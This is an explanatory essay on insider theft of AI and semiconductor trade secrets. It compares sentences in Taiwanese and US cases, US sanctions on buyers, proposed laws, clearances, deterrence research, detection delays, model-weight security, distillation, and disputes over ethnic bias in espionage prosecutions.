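The Intellectual Property and Commercial Court gave its ruling on 27 April 2026.

| Defendant | Part in the case | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
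| Chen Li-ming | Collected the secrets for Tokyo Electron Taiwan | 10 years (prosecutors wanted 14) |
| Chen Wei-chieh | Took photographs using a colleague's account | 6 years |
| Wu Ping-chun | Opened files for Chen Li-ming | 3 years (prosecutors wanted 9) |
| Ko Yi-ping | Opened files for Chen Li-ming | 2 years (prosecutors wanted 7) |
| Lu Yi-yin | Worked for Tokyo Electron Taiwan | 10 months, suspended, and NT$1 million |
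| Tokyo Electron Taiwan | Failed to supervise Chen Li-ming adequately | NT$150 million fine (prosecutors wanted NT$120 million) |

Wu and Ko did not appeal. The Supreme Court rejected the other two engineers' appeals on 30 July 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026).

Wu's sentence was three times as long as Ding's, although Wu seems only to have opened files for a former colleague. Ko's two-year sentence is below the minimum for stealing a core technology, possibly because he confessed. The engineers' sentences became final within 13 months of TSMC's report, while Ding was sentenced almost 32 months after the FBI searched his home.

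The heavier penalties did not stop these engineers. Chen Li-ming started about four months before the penalties took effect and continued for a year and a half afterward. Chen Wei-chieh started five months after they took effect. The engineers may not have known about the new law, or may have assumed that nobody would notice a few photographs. The case can't show how many other engineers the law deterred.

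The company's fine of NT$150 million (about $4.65 million) was small, roughly 0.03% of the Tokyo Electron group's annual sales. According to Taiwan News, the court suspended the fine for three years on condition that the company pay NT$100 million to TSMC and NT$50 million to the treasury, so it costs the same either way. Losing the trust of a major customer would probably hurt Tokyo Electron much more.

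Taiwan tightened the law mainly because of Chinese espionage, but the first company punished under these provisions was a subsidiary of a Japanese supplier. Chipmakers and their suppliers have to exchange a lot of technical detail to make new machines work. An engineer who misjudges what he may tell a supplier risks years in prison under a law this broad, so some will share less than they should.

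South Korea has a similar law and its own list of national core technologies. Anyone who leaks one abroad faces at least three years in prison. Until July 2025, prosecutors had to prove that the leaker's purpose was to have the technology used abroad, but since then they have only had to prove that the leaker knew it would be. In February 2025 a Seoul trial court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years for passing the company's 18-nanometre memory-chip process to ChangXin Memory Technologies, a Chinese competitor.

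### American sanctions on foreign buyers

The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act became law on 5 January 2023. It requires the president to report to Congress every year on foreign people and companies involved in serious thefts of American trade secrets, and to impose sanctions on them. No court has to convict anyone. The act, as compiled in the U.S. Code, applies when:

- the theft took place on or after 5 January 2023;
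- it contributed materially to a significant threat to the country's security, foreign policy, economic health or financial stability, or is reasonably likely to result in one;
- the foreign party took part in the theft or benefited from it, and knew or should have known about it.

The act also covers anyone who gave the theft significant financial support, and the chief executives and directors of the companies involved. The president must impose at least five of twelve penalties on a company, such as freezing its American assets or banning American investment in it. A foreign individual loses access to any American assets and can't get a visa. The president can waive the sanctions in the national interest, and the act expires in January 2030.

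The government first used the act on 24 February 2026, the day a judge sentenced Peter Williams for selling hacking tools. It sanctioned his buyer, the broker Operation Zero, along with its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk, and an affiliated company in the United Arab Emirates, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). Each company received five penalties, the minimum. The Treasury sanctioned all three that day under separate powers against cyberattacks, so the new act added little.

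These sanctions may not have hurt the broker much either. The State Department thought Zelenyuk had set up the Emirati company partly to get around existing sanctions on Russian bank accounts, and he had paid Williams in cryptocurrency.

The second case could have more effect. On 19 October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Ding's start-up, Zhisuan, as well as the Chinese start-up programme MiraclePlus and three of its affiliates. Report's *США ввели санкции против пяти структур, связанных с гражданином Китая* (2026) confirms that the legal basis was the same act. Zhisuan was already defunct, according to Ding's lawyers, but MiraclePlus is an active investor. Two companies it has backed are considering stock-market listings in Hong Kong, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

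The State Department said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. MiraclePlus denied investing and said the sanctions came without warning. Ding had agreed to give a MiraclePlus affiliate 7% of his company, but the agreement doesn't prove that the company received any money. A criminal court would have had to settle that question before punishing MiraclePlus.

The act could not be used against Ding because it applies only to foreigners, a group that does not include permanent residents of the United States like him. Part of what he did also happened too early, since he began uploading files more than seven months before the earliest date the act covers.

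Seven weeks before the sanctions, the judge who had acquitted Ding of intending to help the Chinese government sentenced him on the basis of little or no financial loss. The State Department nevertheless concluded that the theft was serious enough to threaten the United States. The decisions are compatible because the legal tests differ, but officials find it easier to sanction a buyer than to convict a thief of espionage. The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal, according to Business Standard's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

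Sanctions make an insider's secrets less valuable to the buyer. Suppose a secret is worth *V* to a foreign company, and there is a chance *q* of sanctions that would cost the company *S*. The most it can sensibly pay an insider is

*V* − *q* × *S*

If a secret is worth $10 million to a buyer who faces a 20% chance of sanctions costing $30 million, the highest sensible bribe falls from $10 million to $4 million. For a buyer with no American business to lose, the cost of sanctions, *S*, is close to zero, so the limit stays at about $10 million. Much the same is true of a foreign intelligence service.

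Sanctions also strain relations with China, which may retaliate against American companies there. Its commerce ministry expressed "firm opposition" to the October measures and promised unspecified "necessary measures" in response.

### Bills and official plans

Most recent American proposals would make AI secrets harder to take, without raising the penalty for taking them:

- *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, told several departments to help AI developers protect themselves against hackers and insiders. It is government policy but created no new crimes.
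- The annual defence act that became law in December 2025 told the Defense Department to write security requirements for its AI suppliers, covering insider threats as well as hacking.
- The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act would have the National Security Agency, the government's main electronic spying agency, write a guide to protecting advanced AI from foreign theft. Members of the House introduced it in June 2025.
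- The Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act would ban the export of AI technology and intellectual property to China, and imports from there. Senator Josh Hawley introduced it in January 2025. The text on govinfo, the government's publishing site, would add a new section to the federal criminal code.

Both bills went to committee and will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. Hawley's would affect insiders more. An engineer who sent a training method to China could be guilty even if his employer had protected it too poorly for it to count as a trade secret. But the ban would also cover much ordinary research and trade.

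### Security clearances for laboratory staff

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI companies could not keep out foreign spies without government help and that their staff would eventually need security clearances.

A security clearance doesn't lengthen anyone's sentence for theft, because the secrets would still be protected only by trade-secret law. It can only help employers choose people, by revealing debts and foreign ties, and perhaps help catch those who steal. Clearances also fail fairly often, as happened with Jonathan Toebbe.

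The main drawback of requiring security clearances is the loss of foreign researchers, since normally only American citizens can get one. MacroPolo, a research group, estimated in 2024 that 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their undergraduate degrees in China, slightly more than in the United States. Some have become citizens, but many have not. A citizenship rule would have kept Ding away from Google's designs, but it would also have excluded every other non-citizen who worked on them.

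The best-known warning is the case of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. He had worked on American military projects during the Second World War and applied for US citizenship in 1949. In 1950 the government accused him of being a communist, which he denied, and withdrew his clearance. It then kept him in the country for five years, hoping his knowledge would go out of date, before letting him go in 1955 to China, where he led the development of the country's first ballistic missiles.

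Suspicion can affect many researchers who are never accused of anything, though few matter as much as Qian did. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin, Li and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities after a Justice Department campaign against Chinese espionage led to the prosecution of several academics. About 61% had thought about leaving the country. Many of them may never leave, and worried researchers may have been more likely to answer. But an AI researcher who does leave can immediately start work at a Chinese competitor and use everything he remembers.

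A company could limit the damage by requiring clearances only for the few people who can copy model weights. This would do little to protect training methods, which far more people need to know.

### Classifying AI research

An insider who sold a classified training method to a foreign government could go to prison for life. Prosecutors would not have to prove what the method was worth, and they would avoid most of the argument over whether its owner had kept it secret.

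U.S. officials can normally classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. To classify a company's own research, the government would have to bring it under a contract, or Congress would have to pass a law like the one for nuclear weapons data. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 is a limited precedent. It lets the government forbid the publication of a private inventor's patent application, and violating such an order carries up to two years in prison. An AI company can avoid such an order by not applying for a patent.

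In 1978 the government imposed one of these orders on George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin who had designed an encryption device with university funding. It withdrew the order after protests. Encryption later became essential to online banking and shopping, so keeping such work secret would have held back a large industry. AI is already used far more widely than encryption was in 1978, so wrongly keeping AI work secret would do more harm.

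Classification could also make some thieves harder to punish, as secrecy did in the cases of Ted Hall and Peter Lee. If prosecutors had to drop one case in three to protect classified AI research, sentences in the remaining cases would have to be 50% longer to keep the expected prison term the same.

Outsiders would also find it harder to check whether AI systems are safe. Companies now publish some of their test results, and independent researchers find faults that the companies missed. Officials can use secrecy to hide embarrassing facts as well as dangerous ones. In 1947 a US Atomic Energy Commission official ordered that documents about experiments on people be kept secret if they might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits.

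### A government-run project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress create a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Congress has not done so. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which he compared with the Manhattan Project. But it is meant to apply AI to scientific research, and the leading AI companies remain private.

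Clearances, classification and espionage law would all protect a government AI project, and the FBI would probably watch it more closely than it watches a company. But the Manhattan Project had all these protections and still lost its most important secret to the Soviet Union. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted scientists to know only what their own jobs required. Robert Oppenheimer, the director at Los Alamos, insisted that they discuss their work openly because it sped up progress, and Klaus Fuchs, a physicist spying for the Soviet Union, learned from those discussions.

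Rival governments might also try harder to steal from such a project or sabotage it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued this in *Superintelligence Strategy*, predicting that China would not stand by while the United States tried to gain a decisive lead. And a single project would put a very powerful technology under the control of a few officials, with no competitors to expose its failures.

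### What happens to whistleblowers

Anyone who reports wrongdoing at an AI company may have to reveal its secrets. US trade-secret law protects people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They can also include the secret in a court filing under seal. An employer that doesn't mention these rights in its confidentiality agreements can't claim extra damages or legal fees from an employee.

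This protection doesn't cover an engineer who warns officials about a danger that isn't illegal, which could easily happen because few laws govern AI. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which senators from both parties introduced in May 2025, would forbid companies to punish staff for reporting either crimes or serious dangers to public safety. It too will lapse in January 2027 if Congress hasn't passed it.

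An engineer who gives a company document to a journalist risks dismissal and a lawsuit. But prosecutors would usually find it hard to convict him of trade-secret theft, because they would have to prove that he intended someone other than the owner to profit from it. If the government had classified the same document, he could go to prison under the Espionage Act, which makes no exception for disclosures in the public interest.

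## Whether heavier penalties reduce theft

Taiwan's long sentences and US sanctions both rest on the belief that heavier penalties will deter some would-be thieves. The cases described so far don't establish whether this is true, but they do show that courts punish insiders unevenly.

| Defendant | Setting | Gain sought | Convicted of | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | State weapons programme | Mainly political, though he later took some money | Passing secrets, under British law | 14 years |
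| Jonathan Toebbe | US Navy | $5 million | Conspiring to communicate Restricted Data | 19 years 4 months |
| Jinchao Wei | US Navy | Small payments, just over $12,000 in all | Espionage | 16 years 8 months |
| Peter Williams | Private defence contractor | About $4 million | Trade-secret theft, two counts | 7 years 3 months |
| Anthony Levandowski | Google | A start-up, which Uber bought for about $680 million | Trade-secret theft, one count | 18 months, with a pardon before he served any |
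| Linwei Ding | Google | A stake in a Chinese AI company | Trade-secret theft, seven counts | A day less than 12 months |
| Xiaolang Zhang | Apple | A job at a Chinese carmaker | Trade-secret theft, one count | 120 days |
| Chen Li-ming | Supplier to TSMC in Taiwan | Success in his job | Theft under the National Security Act | 10 years |

Everyone in the table except Fuchs was mainly after money or a better career. The two Navy men got sentences more than twice as long as Williams's, which was the longest of the four under the American trade-secret statute. But sentences under that statute also vary widely, and Williams's was about 22 times as long as Zhang's. The amount of money at stake explains little of the variation in sentences, since Wei's was 11 times as long as Levandowski's.

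All eight were caught, so they are a poor sample of thieves in general. Publicity also affects which cases become known. In *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (2021), the lawyer Andrew Kim found that the Justice Department issued press releases about 83% of defendants with Chinese names but only 51% of those with Western names. A sample drawn from the news will therefore include too many cases with a link to China and too few in which one American company's secrets went to another.

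### What courts usually impose

Kim avoided this problem by working mainly from court filings. His study, carried out with the Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans, covered 276 people charged under the Economic Espionage Act between 1996 and 2020. Court records seldom give a defendant's ethnicity, so he inferred it from names.

| | Western names | Chinese names | All Asian names |
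|---|---|---|---|
| Average sentence after conviction | 12 months | 27 months | 23 months |
| Convicted but not sent to prison | 49% | 20% | 25% |
| Refused bail | 1.6% | 8.2% | 7.5% |
| Never convicted, or convicted only of false statements or similar offences | 11% | 25% | 26% |

Kim reports average sentences, not medians. But since 49% of convicted defendants with Western names received only probation, the median for that group must be close to the shortest prison term in it. If he counted probation as zero months, those who went to prison served about 24 months on average in the Western group and 34 in the Chinese group. Much of the gap between the overall averages would then come from how often each group's defendants went to prison.

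These sentences are not unusual for federal white-collar crime. *What Does Federal Economic Crime Really Look Like?* (Semisch, 2019), a report for the US Sentencing Commission, gives an average of 23 months for everyone sentenced under the theft and fraud guideline in fiscal 2017. The average for securities and investment fraud was 52 months. Only 8 of the 6,068 offenders were in the intellectual-property category, although the commission may have classified some trade-secret thieves elsewhere. The commission's main figures for fiscal 2025 don't help because they group theft, fraud and property destruction together.

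Recent cases fit the same pattern. Peter Kisang Kim, a chip engineer, copied more than 500 files in his last days at Broadcom and consulted some of them in his next job, at a Chinese start-up. Prosecutors charged him with 18 counts, and he pleaded guilty to three. He was sentenced to eight months in September 2022, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison*. Chenguang Gong, who took designs for missile-detecting sensors from a Californian company, was sentenced to 46 months.

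Guy Galanti's case is closer to the spying described in the 2021 argument. While a manager at an Arizona semiconductor company, he secretly sent photographs of a new design to the head of a Taiwanese competitor, and the two invented invoices to cover possible payments to him. In June 2026 a judge sentenced him to time served, a little over nine months, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case*.

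Some lawyers think such sentences are far too light. Lifhits (2024), in *Sentencing Economic Espionage in an Era of Great Power Competition*, cites a New York judge who said in 2018 that nearly everyone sentenced under the statute got between zero and 24 months. Exceptions include Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer who got 20 years in 2022. Lifhits blames the sentencing guidelines' reliance on financial loss, which courts calculate in different ways and sometimes disregard. She would instead base sentences on whether the thief meant to send the secret abroad, whether he meant to help a foreign power, and which industry he stole from.

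Under her scheme, prosecutors in Ding's case would not have needed to show what the theft cost Google. But sentences would match the harm less closely, since stealing a minor document could earn the same term as stealing a company's most valuable design if both were going to the same country. Whether the longer sentences would also prevent thefts is a separate question, which researchers have studied mostly for other kinds of crime.

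### Separating certainty from severity

Comparing places that have long sentences with places that have short ones tells us little. A state may lengthen its sentences because it has a lot of crime, and long sentences also keep offenders off the streets, which reduces crime even if they frighten nobody. The criminologist Daniel Nagin, in *Deterrence*, a 2017 chapter that draws on his 2013 review of the field, looked instead for studies in which the threatened punishment changed for some people but not for others who were otherwise similar:

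- In Florida, courts start treating offenders as adults at 18, and punishment becomes much harsher. Researchers looked for a sudden fall in offending at that age and found a drop too small to distinguish from chance.
- Under California's "three strikes" law, a third serious conviction could mean 25 years or more in prison. People with two strikes had arrest rates about 20% lower than similar people who had stood trial for a second strike but been convicted of something lesser.
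- In Richmond, Virginia, prosecutors began taking gun crimes by convicted felons to federal court, where sentences were much longer. This had no apparent effect on gun killings.
- In an experiment with people who had not paid court fines, the threat of prompt imprisonment made many of them pay, even though the time in jail would have been short.

To measure how the risk of getting caught affects crime, researchers need cases where that risk changes but sentences don't. Terrorism alerts in Washington brought perhaps 50% more police to the area around the National Mall for reasons unrelated to local crime, and crime there fell. In a separate experiment, researchers randomly assigned some high-crime spots roughly double the usual patrols, and calls about crime fell by 6% to 13%.

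Nagin concludes that the certainty of *apprehension* deters crime, and that lengthening already long sentences does little or nothing. The evidence concerns the risk of getting caught, and it doesn't show that making prison more likely after an arrest would have the same effect. Chalfin and McCrary (2017) reviewed the economics research in *Criminal Deterrence* and also found far less evidence that harsher punishment deters crime than that policing does. They found considerable evidence that good lawful jobs reduce crime as well, which is mildly encouraging for companies whose engineers can become wealthy by changing employers. Tyler (2025) ranks the speed of punishment between certainty and severity.

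Some of this follows from arithmetic. Durlauf and Nagin compare combinations of risk and sentence length that have the same product. Suppose one thief faces a 50% chance of one year in prison and another a 5% chance of ten years, so that each can expect half a year on average. If a year in prison costs *c* and someone gives later years less weight, at a yearly discount rate *r*, a sentence of *L* years costs

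*c* × (1 − e^(−*rL*)) / *r*

If *c* is $500,000, the invented figure from the earlier examples, and *r* is 10%, one year costs about $476,000 and ten years cost about $3.16 million instead of $5 million. The expected cost is therefore $238,000 for the thief who will probably be caught and $158,000 for the one who probably won't.

Nagin points out that people can lose their job and their standing from an arrest alone. If getting caught destroys a career worth $1 million, the totals become $738,000 and $208,000, which widens the gap between them.

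### Do the findings apply to engineers?

Most of this evidence comes from street crime, often committed by young men, and trade-secret thieves are a different group. The Cipher Brief's *Trade Secret Theft Trends* examined 22 cases decided between 2010 and 2016, in which the offenders' average age was 49 and 55% had advanced engineering degrees. The sample is small and selected, but people with this background can look up the penalty and usually plan further ahead than a teenager stealing a car, so sentence length may matter more to them.

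More police on the street will hardly deter engineers from stealing AI secrets. When German soldiers arrested Denmark's police force in 1944, robbery rose sharply but fraud was less affected. An employer's security team is the engineer's equivalent of a police patrol.

Many trade-secret thieves get probation, and the fines experiment suggests that a short but likely prison term can change behaviour. Nagin thinks each extra year deters less than the one before, so raising a sentence from ten years to twenty probably achieves little. There is a better case for making sure that convicted thieves serve a year than for raising the maximum to twenty.

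Research on business crime offers some support for monitoring over punishment. In *What Works?*, Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016) pooled studies of corporate offending and found the most promising results where regulators inspected companies regularly and combined several measures. They studied companies that broke regulations, so their findings apply more to buyers of stolen secrets than to the insiders who take them.

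A direct test would need a law that changed the penalty for stealing secrets and a reliable count of thefts before and after. Taiwan made such a change in 2023. A reliable count is much harder to get, since detected thefts could rise simply because prosecutors were trying harder.

### How thefts come to light

The cases for which the first warning is known suggest that companies find thefts slowly.

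| Theft | First warning | Time since the first copying or offer |
|---|---|---|
| xAI's code (alleged) | xAI's routine review of its leak-detection logs | 17 days |
| Toebbe's submarine secrets | The foreign government he had approached | About 8 months until the FBI had his package |
| Levandowski's lidar files | Staff leaving Google's car project to join him | About 10 months until Google found the download |
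| Ding's supercomputer designs | His appearance in Beijing as a chief executive | 19 months |
| TSMC's 2-nanometre process | Irregularities that TSMC noticed | Nearly 2 years |
| Williams's hacking tools | The FBI's discovery that a foreign broker had the code | About 2½ years |

Only xAI and TSMC seem to have discovered the theft by monitoring their own systems. In the other cases, the first warning came from the buyer's side or from something the thief did in public. FDD's *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026) notes that Google's logs provided good evidence against Ding but didn't prevent the theft. Logs raise the chance of detection only if the company reads them promptly.

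Prosecutions are rare. Kim found that prosecutors charged about 16 people a year under the Economic Espionage Act in the first three years after Trump took office in 2017, up from about 10 a year before 2009. TRAC, a data service at Syracuse University, had recorded only six prosecutions and three convictions for trade-secret theft in fiscal 2026 by August, although its count may leave out cases that mainly concern another crime.

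Nobody knows how many thefts occur each year. If 500 insiders a year stole trade secrets, an invented figure, sixteen defendants would mean that about 3% of thieves face charges. If every thief charged went to prison, lengthening the sentence from one year to two would add about $16,000 to a thief's expected penalty. Raising the chance of punishment to 30%, with the sentence still at one year, would add more than $130,000, before counting the lost career.

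Companies have reasons not to call the FBI. A trial may expose more of the secret, take up engineers' time, and show customers that the company can't protect its data. Investors may also react. Fang and Li (2021), in *Red Scare?*, studied share prices after charges under the Economic Espionage Act. SCCEI's *Racial Profiling under the Economic Espionage Act*, a Stanford summary of their work, reports that the market's reaction to a victim company was much weaker when the defendant was of Chinese descent. An AI start-up about to raise money has good reason to dismiss a thief quietly and get its files back.

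A thief who is quietly dismissed still loses his job and any unvested shares. But if the next employer never hears why he left, he keeps most of his career, and losing that may be the largest part of the penalty. A company that stays silent protects itself but puts his next employer at risk.

Leaving the country also lowers the chance of punishment. Kim found that 17 defendants, about 6% of the total, were abroad and out of reach when prosecutors charged them. Some may never have been in the United States. Only one of the 249 defendants released on bail fled the country. The risk of flight is therefore mostly in the weeks before charges are filed, when a suspect still has a passport. The FBI searched Ding's home one day before his flight to Beijing. When a suspect is about to leave, a faster investigation is more useful than a longer sentence.

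### Reducing the number of insiders to deter

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) leaves penalties to others and concentrates on what companies can do. It lists bribery and coercion of staff, hacking and physical break-ins among the ways an attacker might get a model. It recommends keeping copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, giving fewer people access to them, and running a programme to spot insider threats. It also warns that companies would need years of work and government help to withstand the most capable states.

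Monitoring raises an insider's chance of getting caught, and restricted access leaves fewer people for a buyer to approach. If an engineer can use a model every day without being able to copy it, the length of the sentence for copying it hardly matters. Restricting access works less well for training methods, which researchers have to know to do their jobs, so companies depend more on deterrence to protect them.

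### When the buyer is a foreign state

A government that wants a stolen model can offer the thief refuge as well as money. China has no extradition treaty with the United States, so a thief who flees there may never be tried in an American court. A 20-year sentence would therefore deter him little more than a one-year sentence.

This seriously limits what penalties can do, but it applies less to insiders who stay in their jobs, because they can be arrested at any time. Those are the insiders a foreign intelligence service values most. Exile is also a penalty, particularly for someone with a house, a spouse's career and children at school in California. It lasts longer than most of the sentences in Kim's study, and a heavier sentence makes it harder to come home. Living abroad also doesn't fully protect people from arrest. Belgium arrested Yanjun Xu, the intelligence officer, and extradited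 him to the United States. Thieves and handlers who expect a long sentence have to be careful where they travel for the rest of their lives.

Sanctions do little against a foreign army or intelligence service that buys stolen secrets, so an American company has to protect itself from such buyers mainly by preventing the theft.

### Copying a model without an insider

A rival can also use distillation, which means training its own model on the answers of an existing one. It needs only accounts with the service, which it can open under false names. The Next Web reports that the White House has promised to share intelligence about Chinese distillation with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Critics of heavier penalties can fairly question how much it helps to deter engineers from stealing when a competitor can copy the product from outside.

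The copy lacks the original model's weights and training methods, though. Distillation also doesn't work on a model that the company has not released. Ding's documents described chips and the software that connects them, and nobody could have learned those details from any number of chatbot answers.

Distillation reduces the amount a buyer should be willing to pay an insider. Suppose a stolen model is worth $10 million to a buyer, and distillation would provide $7 million of that value at a cost of $1 million. The buyer would gain $6 million from distillation, so it should pay an insider at most $4 million. If the company detects and blocks suspicious accounts, distillation becomes less useful and that maximum rises again. A company that closes one route therefore needs to watch the other more closely.

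Heavier penalties for insiders may push some buyers towards distillation. The company is still better off if those buyers get less from distillation than they would have from an insider, and distillation at least leaves a record of queries on the company's servers.

### The dispute over ethnic bias

People of Asian descent made up 27% of those charged under the Economic Espionage Act before 2009 and about two-thirds under the Obama administration. Kim says that level continued under Trump. These defendants were more than twice as likely as those with Western names to avoid conviction for any serious crime, and Kim takes this as a sign that prosecutors may have accused more innocent people. Fang and Li found that defendants of Chinese heritage faced more counts on average but were convicted on fewer, and that those found guilty tended to get harsher sentences.

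The best-known case is that of Xiaoxing Xi, head of Temple University's physics department. In 2015 armed FBI agents arrested him at home, and prosecutors accused him of sending China the design of a secret device called a pocket heater. The plans he sent were for a different device, which was already public, and prosecutors dropped the charges. Kim's *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”* (2018) argues that prosecutors may sometimes file charges too early because weak evidence looks stronger to them when the suspect fits their idea of a spy.

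The Justice Department has denied bias. When asked about its dropped cases against Xi and against Sherry Chen, a government employee, it said in early 2016 that prosecutors and the FBI had given assurances that race, ethnicity and national origin played no role. In February 2022, the department ended the China Initiative, its campaign against Chinese economic espionage. Matthew Olsen, who ran its national security division, said he had seen no sign that bias drove decisions, but that the initiative had created a harmful perception that the department treated people with ties to China differently.

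Factors other than bias could explain part of the disparity. China's government and companies deliberately recruit people of Chinese descent, and Kim accepts that they may have committed a growing share of these thefts. He couldn't control for how valuable the secrets were, so the longer sentences may partly reflect more serious crimes. A dropped charge also doesn't prove that the defendant was innocent. Mulvenon, in *Economic Espionage and Trade Secret Theft Cases in the US*, criticises Kim's methods and argues that nationality, not ethnicity, is the key factor in these cases.

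Nationality doesn't easily explain who escapes conviction. In Kim's data, as many as one in three Asian American defendants may have been falsely accused, compared with 26% of all defendants with Asian names. If prosecutors had only been pursuing foreign nationals, we would expect the charges against citizens to be at least as well founded as the others. But Kim treated defendants as citizens unless the documents identified them as foreign, so he may have included some permanent residents. The difference suggests prejudice and is hard to explain away entirely, but it doesn't prove it.

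Wrongful charges also weaken deterrence. A penalty discourages theft only to the extent that stealing makes punishment more likely. If a thief has a 5% chance of facing charges and an innocent colleague of Chinese origin has a 1% chance, stealing adds only four percentage points to the colleague's risk. Longer prison sentences increase what both stand to lose.

The damage to detection may be greater. Prosecutors charged Sherry Chen with making a false statement partly because she told investigators she thought she had last seen a former classmate in 2011, when it had been 2012. Kim argues that loyal scientists learn from such charges not to talk to the FBI at all. Chinese-born engineers are often the colleagues best placed to notice an approach from a Chinese recruiter, so investigators who frighten them into silence are less likely to hear about these approaches.
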